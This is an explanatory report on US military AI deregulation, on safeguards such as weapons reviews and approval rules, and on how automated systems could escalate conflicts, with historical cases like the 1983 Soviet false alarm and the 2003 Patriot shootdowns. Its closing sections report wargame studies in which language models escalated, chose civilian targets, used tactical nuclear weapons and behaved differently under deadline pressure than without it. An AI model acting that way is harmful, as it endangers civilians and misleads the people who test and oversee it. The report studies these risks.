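# AI deregulation and the safeguards that keep military AI from escalating conflict

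## What do deregulation, safeguards and escalation mean here?

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces. It includes autonomous weapons, software that supports commanders' decisions, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis, according to *Frequently asked questions* by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war. In January 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) announced that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects in development, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

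Since January 2025 the US government has withdrawn or rewritten many of its rules on AI. The question is whether fewer binding rules leave enough safeguards to keep AI from widening a conflict. A safeguard is any requirement that limits how armed forces build, test, approve or use a military AI system. Safeguards range from laws to little more than promises, so counting the withdrawn rules is not enough to answer the question.

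### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition comes from *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on such weapons (Directive 3000.09 for short). One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended warships for decades. The crew sets the criteria and switches it on. The gun then finds and fires at incoming missiles or aircraft on its own, because a missile arrives too fast for a person to approve each burst.

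Autonomous weapons don't require AI, and some definitions are broad enough to include landmines. AI matters because it could let such weapons operate in cluttered, changing surroundings and target individual people. The exact boundary of the category is still disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes how the Pentagon is pushing to put AI in its weapons while no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

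A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or courses of action but formally leaves the decision to a person. The best-known American one is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies and US forces use in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a strike is ordered. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live drone or satellite video and draw a yellow box around each. A user picks one, compares the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or other weapon that could reach it, and orders the strike from the same screen.

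In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what they could have managed without it. That is an average of at least one target every 86 seconds. Many people presumably worked in parallel, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone looked at each target.

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, divide targeting into four phases: setting objectives, choosing targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons work only in the third phase, while decision-support systems can influence several. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, it can attack at once, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software does harm only if a person acts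 on it.

That person does provide protection, but how much depends on how carefully they check the software's output. Blanchard and Bruun warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which can turn the user into a passive approver. The software can also reduce the number of human steps between approval and attack. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026 that once a person approves a target, the system can complete the link from sensor to weapon by itself.

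People often describe the human role with the image of a loop:

- A person "in the loop" must act before each attack can happen, as the Maven user does by ordering a strike.
- A person "on the loop" supervises a weapon that attacks by itself and can stop it, as a ship's crew can with the Phalanx.
- When people are "out of the loop", the weapon attacks with no human involvement. A senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry claimed in June 2026 that drones with no human oversight had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. Nobody has yet proved the claim.

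These phrases describe a person's position in the decision process, but not how much that person can do. A supervisor is "on the loop" whether they have two seconds to react or ten minutes. The United States does not require a "human in the loop", though many people assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out, before the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. The revised standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves much room for disagreement about what is appropriate.

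### Safeguards by stage

Safeguards can apply at any stage, from a system's design to a phone call between governments after something has gone wrong. The examples for the first six stages below come from Directive 3000.09.

| Stage | What a safeguard does there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Builds limits into the system | A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area must break off or go back to the operator |
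| Testing | Finds failures before an enemy does | Trials under realistic conditions, including an adversary's countermeasures |
| Legal review | Checks the weapon against the law of war and other law | Lawyers examine the weapon before formal development and again before fielding |
| Approval to field | Makes named people answerable for the decision | Senior officials verify the earlier steps before troops receive the weapon |
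| Rules for use | Limits where, when and against whom forces use it | Rules of engagement and operator training |
| Monitoring | Catches problems that appear later | Further tests when the software or the battlefield changes |
| Communication with an adversary | Lowers the chance that one state misreads another | A hotline, or advance notice of an exercise |

The stages depend on one another. Senior officials approve a weapon based on tests of a particular version. If the software then changes and nobody monitors it, the version in use is different from the one they approved.

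Communication with an adversary is the only safeguard in the table that a country cannot arrange alone. It is also the only one that helps mainly after the others have failed. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures.

Decision-support software is harder to fit into the scheme than weapons are. An army could test, review and monitor a system like Maven at every stage, but Directive 3000.09 does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. That wording appears to exclude targeting software, even when the software has more influence than the missile over who is killed.

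### Who can enforce a safeguard

Binding law is the firmest level. Courts can enforce a statute, and in the United States Congress can also withhold funding. Treaties depend more on other states, which can protest, impose sanctions or occasionally go to an international tribunal. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies to military AI. In a submission to the UN, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) stressed that the humans using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. A commander who deliberately attacks civilians can face prosecution whatever the software recommended.

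The chain of command enforces internal military policy, and an officer who ignores it can face discipline, but an outsider usually cannot take a breach to court. A minister can also change it. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, needed no vote in Congress to issue a memo on counter-drone weapons or to replace it. He signed the first version on 28 September 2026 and had issued the replacement by 10 November, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

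Some policies also carry more authority than others. In 2021 the Pentagon set out six tenets for responsible AI in a memo, not a department instruction. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz told reporters. She directed a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, of how AI projects follow the tenets.

A contract binds only the parties that sign it. Either can sue over a breach, and a supplier can refuse to sell on terms it dislikes, though the customer can then go elsewhere. Anthropic's terms restricted the use of its Claude models, which were used in Maven, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded an "any lawful use" term, which requires a supplier to accept every military use that the law permits. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk.

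A voluntary pledge is a commitment by a company or a state that no court or treaty body can enforce. An example is the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, from 2023. Breaking such a pledge damages a state's or company's reputation and perhaps the trust of allies, but governments differ widely in how much they care about this.

The level is independent of the stage, and the same safeguard can sit at different levels in different countries. For example, Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges the states that have joined, including Britain, to review the legality of new weapons. The United States never ratified that protocol, so its weapons lawyers work largely under the Pentagon's own directives. British and American lawyers might review the same missile in much the same way, but the US defense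 secretary, unlike the British one, could rewrite the requirement alone.

### Four kinds of deregulation

Repeal, in which a government withdraws a requirement, is the simplest kind of deregulation. President Trump did this on 5 June 2026, when his memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, replaced President Biden's, NSM-25. Repeal is also the easiest kind to see, because the old text and the date it ended are usually public.

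Weakening a safeguard means keeping the requirement but making it less demanding. Hegseth's counter-drone memo is a debatable example, and not every counter-drone weapon uses AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish their review of a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The Pentagon says the memo does not change the rules on using these weapons in operations.

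Cutting a duplicate review might not reduce safety at all. The effect of the deadline is harder to judge, because ten days could be plenty for a familiar jammer but too short for a new kind of interceptor. Officials must also give a signed explanation when they reject a request, which makes approving it easier than rejecting it.

Non-enforcement means that a rule's text stays the same but nobody makes sure that people follow it. The GAO surveyed officials on 10 Pentagon AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, though the six tenets encourage it. KJZZ reported that the office that helps teach those tenets had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026, a shortage that someone reading only the 2021 memo would not know about. The GAO's sample was small, at 10 of more than 300 projects, and some of those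 were at an early stage.

This report also covers decisions not to adopt a rule, though calling them deregulation stretches the word because they remove nothing. It includes them because a safeguard that governments considered but did not create is as absent as one they repealed, and the weapons spread in the meantime. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose parties decide by consensus, gave their experts two more years to work on the issue of autonomous weapons. A News, a Turkish broadcaster, reported that the members had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules.

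### Three routes to escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. New weapons or new kinds of target raise the intensity, and new territory or new participants widen the scope. How serious a step is depends on how the people fighting see it, and the two sides may see it differently. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose cruise missiles for one air-defence target simply because they suited the job. Serb leaders saw this first use of cruise missiles in the conflict as a major escalation.

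Escalation is deliberate when a government knows it is crossing a line and decides that the gain is worth it. Germany's unrestricted submarine campaign in the First World War was meant to break Britain's war economy, and it helped bring the United States into the war. Escalation is inadvertent when a government acts intentionally but doesn't see that it is crossing a line. In 1950 American leaders dismissed the chance that China would respond to UN forces advancing into North Korea, and China entered the war. Escalation is accidental when it starts with an act that nobody intended. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities for months.

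Each route calls for a different remedy. Threats can deter a government from escalating deliberately, but not from taking a step it does not recognise as escalation. Preventing inadvertent escalation requires better knowledge of which actions the other side would consider escalatory, while preventing accidental escalation requires reliable equipment and tight control.

Most of the safeguards in the table address accidents. Directive 3000.09, for instance, covers "unintended engagements" at length, meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to hit. A weapon could meet those requirements, destroy exactly what its commander chose, and still escalate the conflict by crossing a threshold the commander didn't know about. The two stages most likely to help in that case are rules for use and communication with the adversary.

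The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in a 2024 analysis that "truly inadvertent wars are rare" and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation (CNAS used "inadvertent" loosely, to cover accidents as well). This seems right about how wars begin, and it is a reason to doubt stories in which a single faulty drone starts one. It is less reassuring about how conflicts grow, because leaders can authorise an escalation in response to something the other side did not mean as one. British leaders did this when they bombed Berlin in 1940, as did Chinese leaders when they entered the Korean War.

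## How can military AI turn an incident into a wider conflict?

An incident grows into a wider conflict in steps. An alarm sounds or two ships collide, one government decides what the event means and responds, and the other government then has to interpret that response. Military AI could affect any of these steps, but evidence about one step does not show that the next would follow. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make this point about far larger catastrophes in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where they argue that the initial failure, its spread and the failure of each barrier all need their own explanation. For military AI, the best evidence concerns the initial failure and comes mostly from older automated systems that misclassified allied aircraft or sunlight as missiles. Claims about the later steps rest much more on reasoning.

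### Less time to check an alarm

AI can shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. This gives an adversary less time to respond before losing its own weapons. If it knows this, it has a reason to act on the first report, or to let software act for it, and errors that a second look would have caught can then lead to attacks. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, written by a Harvard study group in 2025, argues that autonomous weapons cut the time from minutes to seconds and so make unintended escalation more likely, though it does not measure the effect.

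The value of a second check depends on how rare real attacks are. In an illustrative example, a hypothetical warning system catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of quiet days, and the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. Ten million days would then contain 100 days with an attack and 9,999,900 quiet ones.

| | One sensor raises an alarm | A second, independent sensor confirms it |
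|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 100 × 0.99 = 99 | 99 × 0.99 ≈ 98 |
| False alarms | 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 | 10,000 × 0.001 ≈ 10 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1% | 98 ÷ (98 + 10) ≈ 91% |

The first sensor raises no alarm on 99.9% of days without an attack, but those days outnumber attacks by 100,000 to 1, so about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. It raises a false alarm roughly every three years, while a real attack comes about once in 270 years. Two sensors both raise a false alarm on the same day about once in 2,700 years.

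If the second sensor also detects an attack, the chance that the alarm is true rises from 1% to 91%. A commander who has to respond before the second sensor reports is acting on an alarm that has only a 1% chance of being true. However, requiring both sensors to agree delays the response by minutes and misses about two attacks in 100 instead of one.

An alarm is more likely to be real during a crisis. If the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 1,000, a single alarm is real about half the time. Leaders are then right to take it more seriously, but they are guessing at the chance of an attack when they are most afraid.

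The 91% figure also holds only if the two sensors fail for different reasons. If the same flaw triggers both, the second sensor repeats the first one's false alarms, and the figure falls back to about 1%. If just one in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also triggers the second, 100 false alarms pass both sensors, on top of the 10 or so that coincide by chance. The figure is then 98 ÷ (98 + 110), or about 47%. If the overlap is one in ten, it is about 9%. Buying a second sensor of the same design, or running the same AI model on both sets of data, could easily create such an overlap.

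### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs what happened. Soviet ground radars could give the country's leaders up to 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. That year the Soviet Union had added satellites to the system to extend the warning to perhaps 30 minutes, and Petrov's centre was responsible for validating their alarms. The system reported one American launch, then a second, and eventually five.

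The three authors guess that sunlight caused the alarm. A single satellite was watching the missile fields at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Its designers had chosen a grazing angle of view to keep out background light. Near the equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight that looked like the glow of a missile's exhaust.

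All five reported launches came from one satellite and probably had one cause, so the later reports added little evidence to the first. Petrov decided that the alarm was false, reasoning that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radar showed nothing unusual. The radar was a second sensor that sunlight on clouds could not trigger. Russia Matters, a website on Russian affairs, reports that he had 10 minutes to decide and that he normally worked on the warning system's software, which presumably helped him doubt it.

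Popular accounts probably overstate Petrov's role when they credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Soviet plans called for retaliation after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, not on an alarm alone, and at least three levels of command stood above his. But a confirmed alarm could have led the General Staff to put nuclear forces on higher alert, at a time when Soviet leaders worried that a coming NATO exercise was cover for an invasion. American commanders might then have had to interpret Soviet preparations without knowing what had caused them.

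Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe Petrov's decision as a kind of disobedience and ask whether military AI could leave room for it. "Disobedience" seems the wrong word, because his centre existed to validate alarms. The Soviet Union was protected because Petrov's job allowed an expert to reject the computer's assessment, and he had enough minutes to do it. The following year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that viewed the American missile fields from a very different angle, so that at least one of the two views would always be free of reflections.

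An AI classifier could fail as the 1983 software did. It learns from examples what launches and ordinary backgrounds look like, and those examples may not include a rare alignment of sun and cloud. Belfer's paper warns of this type of failure, which occurs when conditions differ from a system's training data.

### Automated systems that react to each other

Each side can test its own software and still not know how it will behave against the other side's. Imagine two navies that patrol a disputed strait with uncrewed boats:

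1. One boat's software turns it towards an unknown vessel to get a better view.
2. The other boat's software classifies the approach as a threat and switches on a targeting radar.
3. The first boat's software treats the radar as preparation to fire, jams it and calls in more boats.
4. The second boat's software treats the jamming as the start of an attack and opens fire.

Every step follows a rule that somebody approved, and the exchange could end before an officer on either side understands the first step. The navies could not have tested their software together, because neither would show its own to the other.

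This example is invented, and there is little evidence of the mechanism in war. Fujimoto and Benz warn of cascading failures among several AI models that work together on one side. Making adversaries' systems compatible would be even harder. Sienicki and Sienicki note that financial algorithms can amplify instability in markets. An exchange can suspend trading, but no comparable authority can halt a naval encounter.

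A partial example comes from the Iraq war. On 25 March 2003, the radar of a US Patriot air defence battery locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, killing nobody, as Ding (2024) recounts in *Machine Failing*. Only one side was automated, and a person decided to fire. Still, friendly forces went from a radar lock to a missile strike in a single step, and pilots already feared Patriots because the radars locked on to their aircraft so often.

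### Machine behaviour that looks like intent

The F-16 pilot could see what the radar was doing but not whether anyone meant to shoot at him. Governments also have trouble judging intent. Suppose an autonomous drone crosses a border because of a navigation fault and destroys a vehicle. The neighbouring state infers that somebody ordered the attack and strikes the drone's base. The state that owns the drone ordered no attack, so it regards the strike as unprovoked and retaliates. In the terms used earlier, accidental escalation has become deliberate on both sides.

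Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI makes it harder for a state to explain an incident its military AI caused. States normally settle a misunderstanding by presenting evidence until they agree on what happened. But an AI model can fail in ways that its own developers cannot explain convincingly, and they may be unable to guarantee that it won't fail again. Giving the explanation over a hotline doesn't make it more believable.

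The other side may also doubt that software caused an attack because "the software did it" would be a convenient excuse for a deliberate one, particularly one meant to probe its defences. Yet the same excuse could help a government that wants to avoid a war, since it would lose less face by accepting the excuse than by forgiving an attack that an enemy general ordered. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the two governments already wanted to avoid a war.

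### One error in many copies

An army that installs the same software in all its units also gives them the same flaws. If many units then meet the conditions that trigger a flaw, they make the same mistake at about the same time. Their commanders may take the agreement between units as confirmation, and an adversary who sees similar attacks in several places is likely to suspect a plan. An enemy who learns how to fool one copy of the software can also fool the others. The Belfer Center points out that smaller states can now license commercial AI models for military use. Several states may therefore share the same flaw.

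The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show how one design can fail repeatedly. The Patriot is far older than today's AI, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists it among the weapons with autonomous functions that the United States has fielded for decades. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

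On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the Patriot battery had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and had fired under its self-defence rules. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the equipment had appeared to the aircrew to be working, and that the investigation also faulted the Patriot's classification criteria, firing doctrine and training.

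After this, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody changed the setting. About a week after the F-16 incident, a false missile track appeared. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing the pilot.

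The false track came from the radars themselves. Ding explains that when several Patriots stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. The additional radars had introduced a new error instead of helping to catch the old one.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system was poorly matched to the war in Iraq. Its procedures were largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, there were 41,000 × 60, or about 2.5 million, possible encounters between a unit and a friendly aircraft. An error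 rate of one in a million would produce two or three mistakes. The real number of encounters was surely smaller, since no unit could see every flight, but with so many encounters, even a system that rarely errs can kill friendly aircrews.

The task force recommended more operator involvement and control. Ding doubts that better operators alone would have prevented much, because they had so little time and information to overrule the software. He puts more weight on decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had already shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in operators' training. Hawley traces the automatic mode further back, to Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were unlikely to be. The Army at first told crews not to use the mode, but success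 against Iraqi missiles in 1991 made it complacent.

None of these incidents widened the war. The dead were American and British, and their governments were fighting on the same side. The incidents are good evidence that automation can produce lethal errors despite human supervision, but they cannot show how a hostile or neutral government would have responded.

### Force without a crew at risk

Uncrewed weapons make using force less politically risky. If a drone is shot down over a hostile coast, the government that sent it loses a machine but doesn't face the public reaction to a pilot's death or capture. More missions therefore become acceptable, including some closer to the adversary's territory, and each could lead to a clash. These missions still endanger people on the ground, so the other side may regard them as serious. The Belfer paper predicts lower thresholds for conflict for these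 reasons, but again does not test the claim.

Drones can also reduce escalation because they carry no crew. When an adversary shoots one down, there are no deaths to avenge and no captured pilot to rescue, so the government that lost it can more easily limit its response to a protest. Drones could therefore make clashes more common but each clash less dangerous.

The overall risk of escalation depends on how often clashes occur and how likely each one is to escalate. If clashes became five times as common but each was only a tenth as likely to escalate, the risk would halve. It would rise fivefold if clashes became ten times as common and each was half as likely to escalate. These figures are invented, and it is unclear whether the real risk would rise or fall. Whether governments keep uncrewed missions away from an adversary's most sensitive sites probably matters more than the number of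 missions.

### Threats to nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate, because a country has little to gain from launching a nuclear attack if its enemy could still strike back. Fujimoto and Benz recount how the United States and the Soviet Union came to rely on this during the Cold War. Both kept seeking an advantage through missiles with more warheads and through better defences, and the resulting instability led them to negotiate limits.

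AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by making hidden weapons easier to find. Suppose one state uses it to combine satellite images, sonar recordings and intercepted signals, and appears able to track another's missile submarines and mobile launchers. Even if the tracking doesn't work, the second state may believe it does and fear losing these weapons in a surprise attack. It then moves them, lets lower-ranking commanders launch them or plans to fire earlier. The first state detects these preparations and wonders whether an attack is coming. In a crisis, each state could decide that striking first is less terrible than waiting.

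An attacker would need to be extremely confident of finding every submarine, though. If it had a 90% chance of locating each of ten submarines, independently of the others, its chance of locating all ten would be about 35% (0.9^10). One surviving submarine could destroy several cities. That risk ought to deter a rational government from trying, but it may be less reassuring to the submarines' owner, who can't check what the other side can see.

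Shared networks could also bring nuclear forces into a conventional war. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon strategy to link command systems, use AI to analyse incoming information, and integrate nuclear command and communications. An adversary who attacked such a network to blind conventional forces might appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.

### How AI could reduce escalation

Several of these mechanisms can also make escalation less likely, and speed is the clearest example. If software sorts sensor data in one minute instead of six, a commander with ten minutes to decide gains five minutes to consult a second sensor or telephone a superior. The commander could instead fire five minutes earlier. The software does not determine which the commander does, but the rules for its use might.

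AI could also improve warnings by comparing more sources than a person can follow, including sources that fail for different reasons. Cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise the share of alarms that are true in the illustration from about 1% to about 9%, even with one sensor. Automated defence can prevent escalation more directly by stopping an attack before it kills anyone. The Defense Science Board called the Patriot's missile defence in 2003 "a substantial success". The system engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. Leaders whose people have survived an attack have more freedom to choose a limited response.

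People can make deadly mistakes even when their sensors work. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The official investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had supplied accurate data showing the aircraft climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Software that compared the crew's reports with the altitude data might have detected the contradiction.

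In Ding's account of the Vincennes, the ship's display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on paper during combat. An engineer who had served in Vietnam had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. The design made the crew's error more likely. AI would help most where it gave a crew information they lacked, but a label reading "hostile" could mislead them if they accepted it without question.

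Mistakes like this still happen. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* describes how a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet in December 2024 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during the war with Iran, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. All six crew members survived. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites unnamed sources who said at least one piloted Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. If they are right, removing automation would not have removed the danger. It would be more useful to compare a crew with AI to the same crew without it, under the same pressure, but accident reports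 cannot provide that comparison.

More precise strikes could also reduce the risk of escalation. The Belfer Center describes systems that pause an attack when they detect civilians or the markings on humanitarian sites. Fewer civilian deaths would mean less pressure on the other side's leaders to retaliate. But a precise strike can still cause inadvertent escalation, for instance when the intended target is a nuclear power's early-warning radar.

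## What have experiments shown about AI advice in a crisis?

In an experiment, researchers can change one detail of a crisis and keep everything else the same, which they can't do with accident reports. Since 2024, most such experiments have used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers give the model a description of a fictional crisis and a list of actions, then record which ones it picks.

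The Pentagon already wants to use language models as planning aids. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several programmes, including Thunderforge, in which Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft are building a system that drafts operations plans and proposes courses of action, with a person overseeing it. How much that person protects against escalation depends on how often the model proposes something dangerous and how often the person notices. The experiments provide far more evidence about how often models make dangerous proposals than about how often people notice them.

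### The first wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. A separate model summarised the consequences, and the eight copies read the summary before their next move. The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, from three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

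All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly and sometimes in the scenario that started calmly. The countries tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are now obsolete, so the study is mainly of historical interest. It also had no human players, so it could not show whether people running the same countries would have been more careful.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared national-security experts with language models in a war game. They divided 214 experts into 48 teams, each advising the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. Chinese militia boats faced an American carrier group that had a new AI-enabled weapon. In the game's second half, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to plan a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams of experts in the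 same game, with 80 games for each configuration.

The researchers found no significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the game's 21 possible actions. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. By this count, GPT-3.5 was closest to the experts, but it was also the most likely of the three models to fire on Chinese vessels. The count gives firing on a ship the same weight as gathering intelligence.

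The simulated discussions were also poor. Lamparth and colleagues describe their "farcical harmony", and telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices. A commander who read such a discussion could mistake the agreement for a consensus reached through debate.

Given these results, a rule that only requires a person to approve AI advice may let through plausible advice that experts would disagree with. A model that agrees with experts on about half the actions will often sound competent, so the approver may have no obvious reason to look harder at the other half.

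### How much the settings matter

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, asked whether users without technical training could reduce escalation. They reran the wargame by Rivera and colleagues from its calm start, using a small model from the French company Mistral that they expected to escalate readily because it had little safety training.

The researchers first changed the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. They then returned it to 1 and added short passages to the prompt. They ran each version ten times and scored each action, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack, so a lower score means less escalation.

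| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

In the original version, each country took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per game, or about six in total across eight countries and ten games. With the de-escalation instruction, they took none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

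Ten runs of one small model can't fully support that conclusion. Some escalation remained in every version, and on the last day the score was 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction, against 11.1 without it. The game also didn't measure whether countries achieved their goals, so a model that always advised doing nothing could have outscored one that gave good advice. Still, the large reductions suggest that escalation isn't a fixed trait of language models.

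Instructions can also backfire. Lamparth and colleagues compared briefings with and without the president's three priorities, which were, in order, to protect American personnel, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the priorities. It may have been putting American lives first, as the list required, but an official who added "avoid escalating" to the briefing would probably not have expected the model to fire more often.

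The person who approves a recommendation normally doesn't see the temperature setting or the full prompt. Requiring human approval therefore leaves both up to whoever configured the system, unless a separate rule requires someone to test the settings and keep them fixed.

### Which targets the models chose

Escalation scores don't measure whether an attack would be legal, so Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and examined the targets the models chose. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. All three models broke this rule by choosing civilian targets, at rates between 16.7% and 66.7%.

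The models differed widely. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini averaged 0.90. An officer reviewing Llama's proposals would have to reject about 74% of its civilian strikes (1 − 0.90 ÷ 3.47) to match Gemini's average without any review. The official who picks the model may therefore affect civilian deaths more than the officer who approves the strikes.

The models also accepted more harm as the conflicts went on. The average on Drinkall's measure of simulated civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Such a gradual rise is hard for an approver to catch because each proposal looks much like the previous one. A fixed limit on acceptable casualties would make the rise easier to notice.

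### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

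In 95% of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. When the scenario set a final turn, it used them in every game and won 75% of its games against other models. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Even so, a model that seems restrained in a test without time pressure may not stay restrained in a real crisis.

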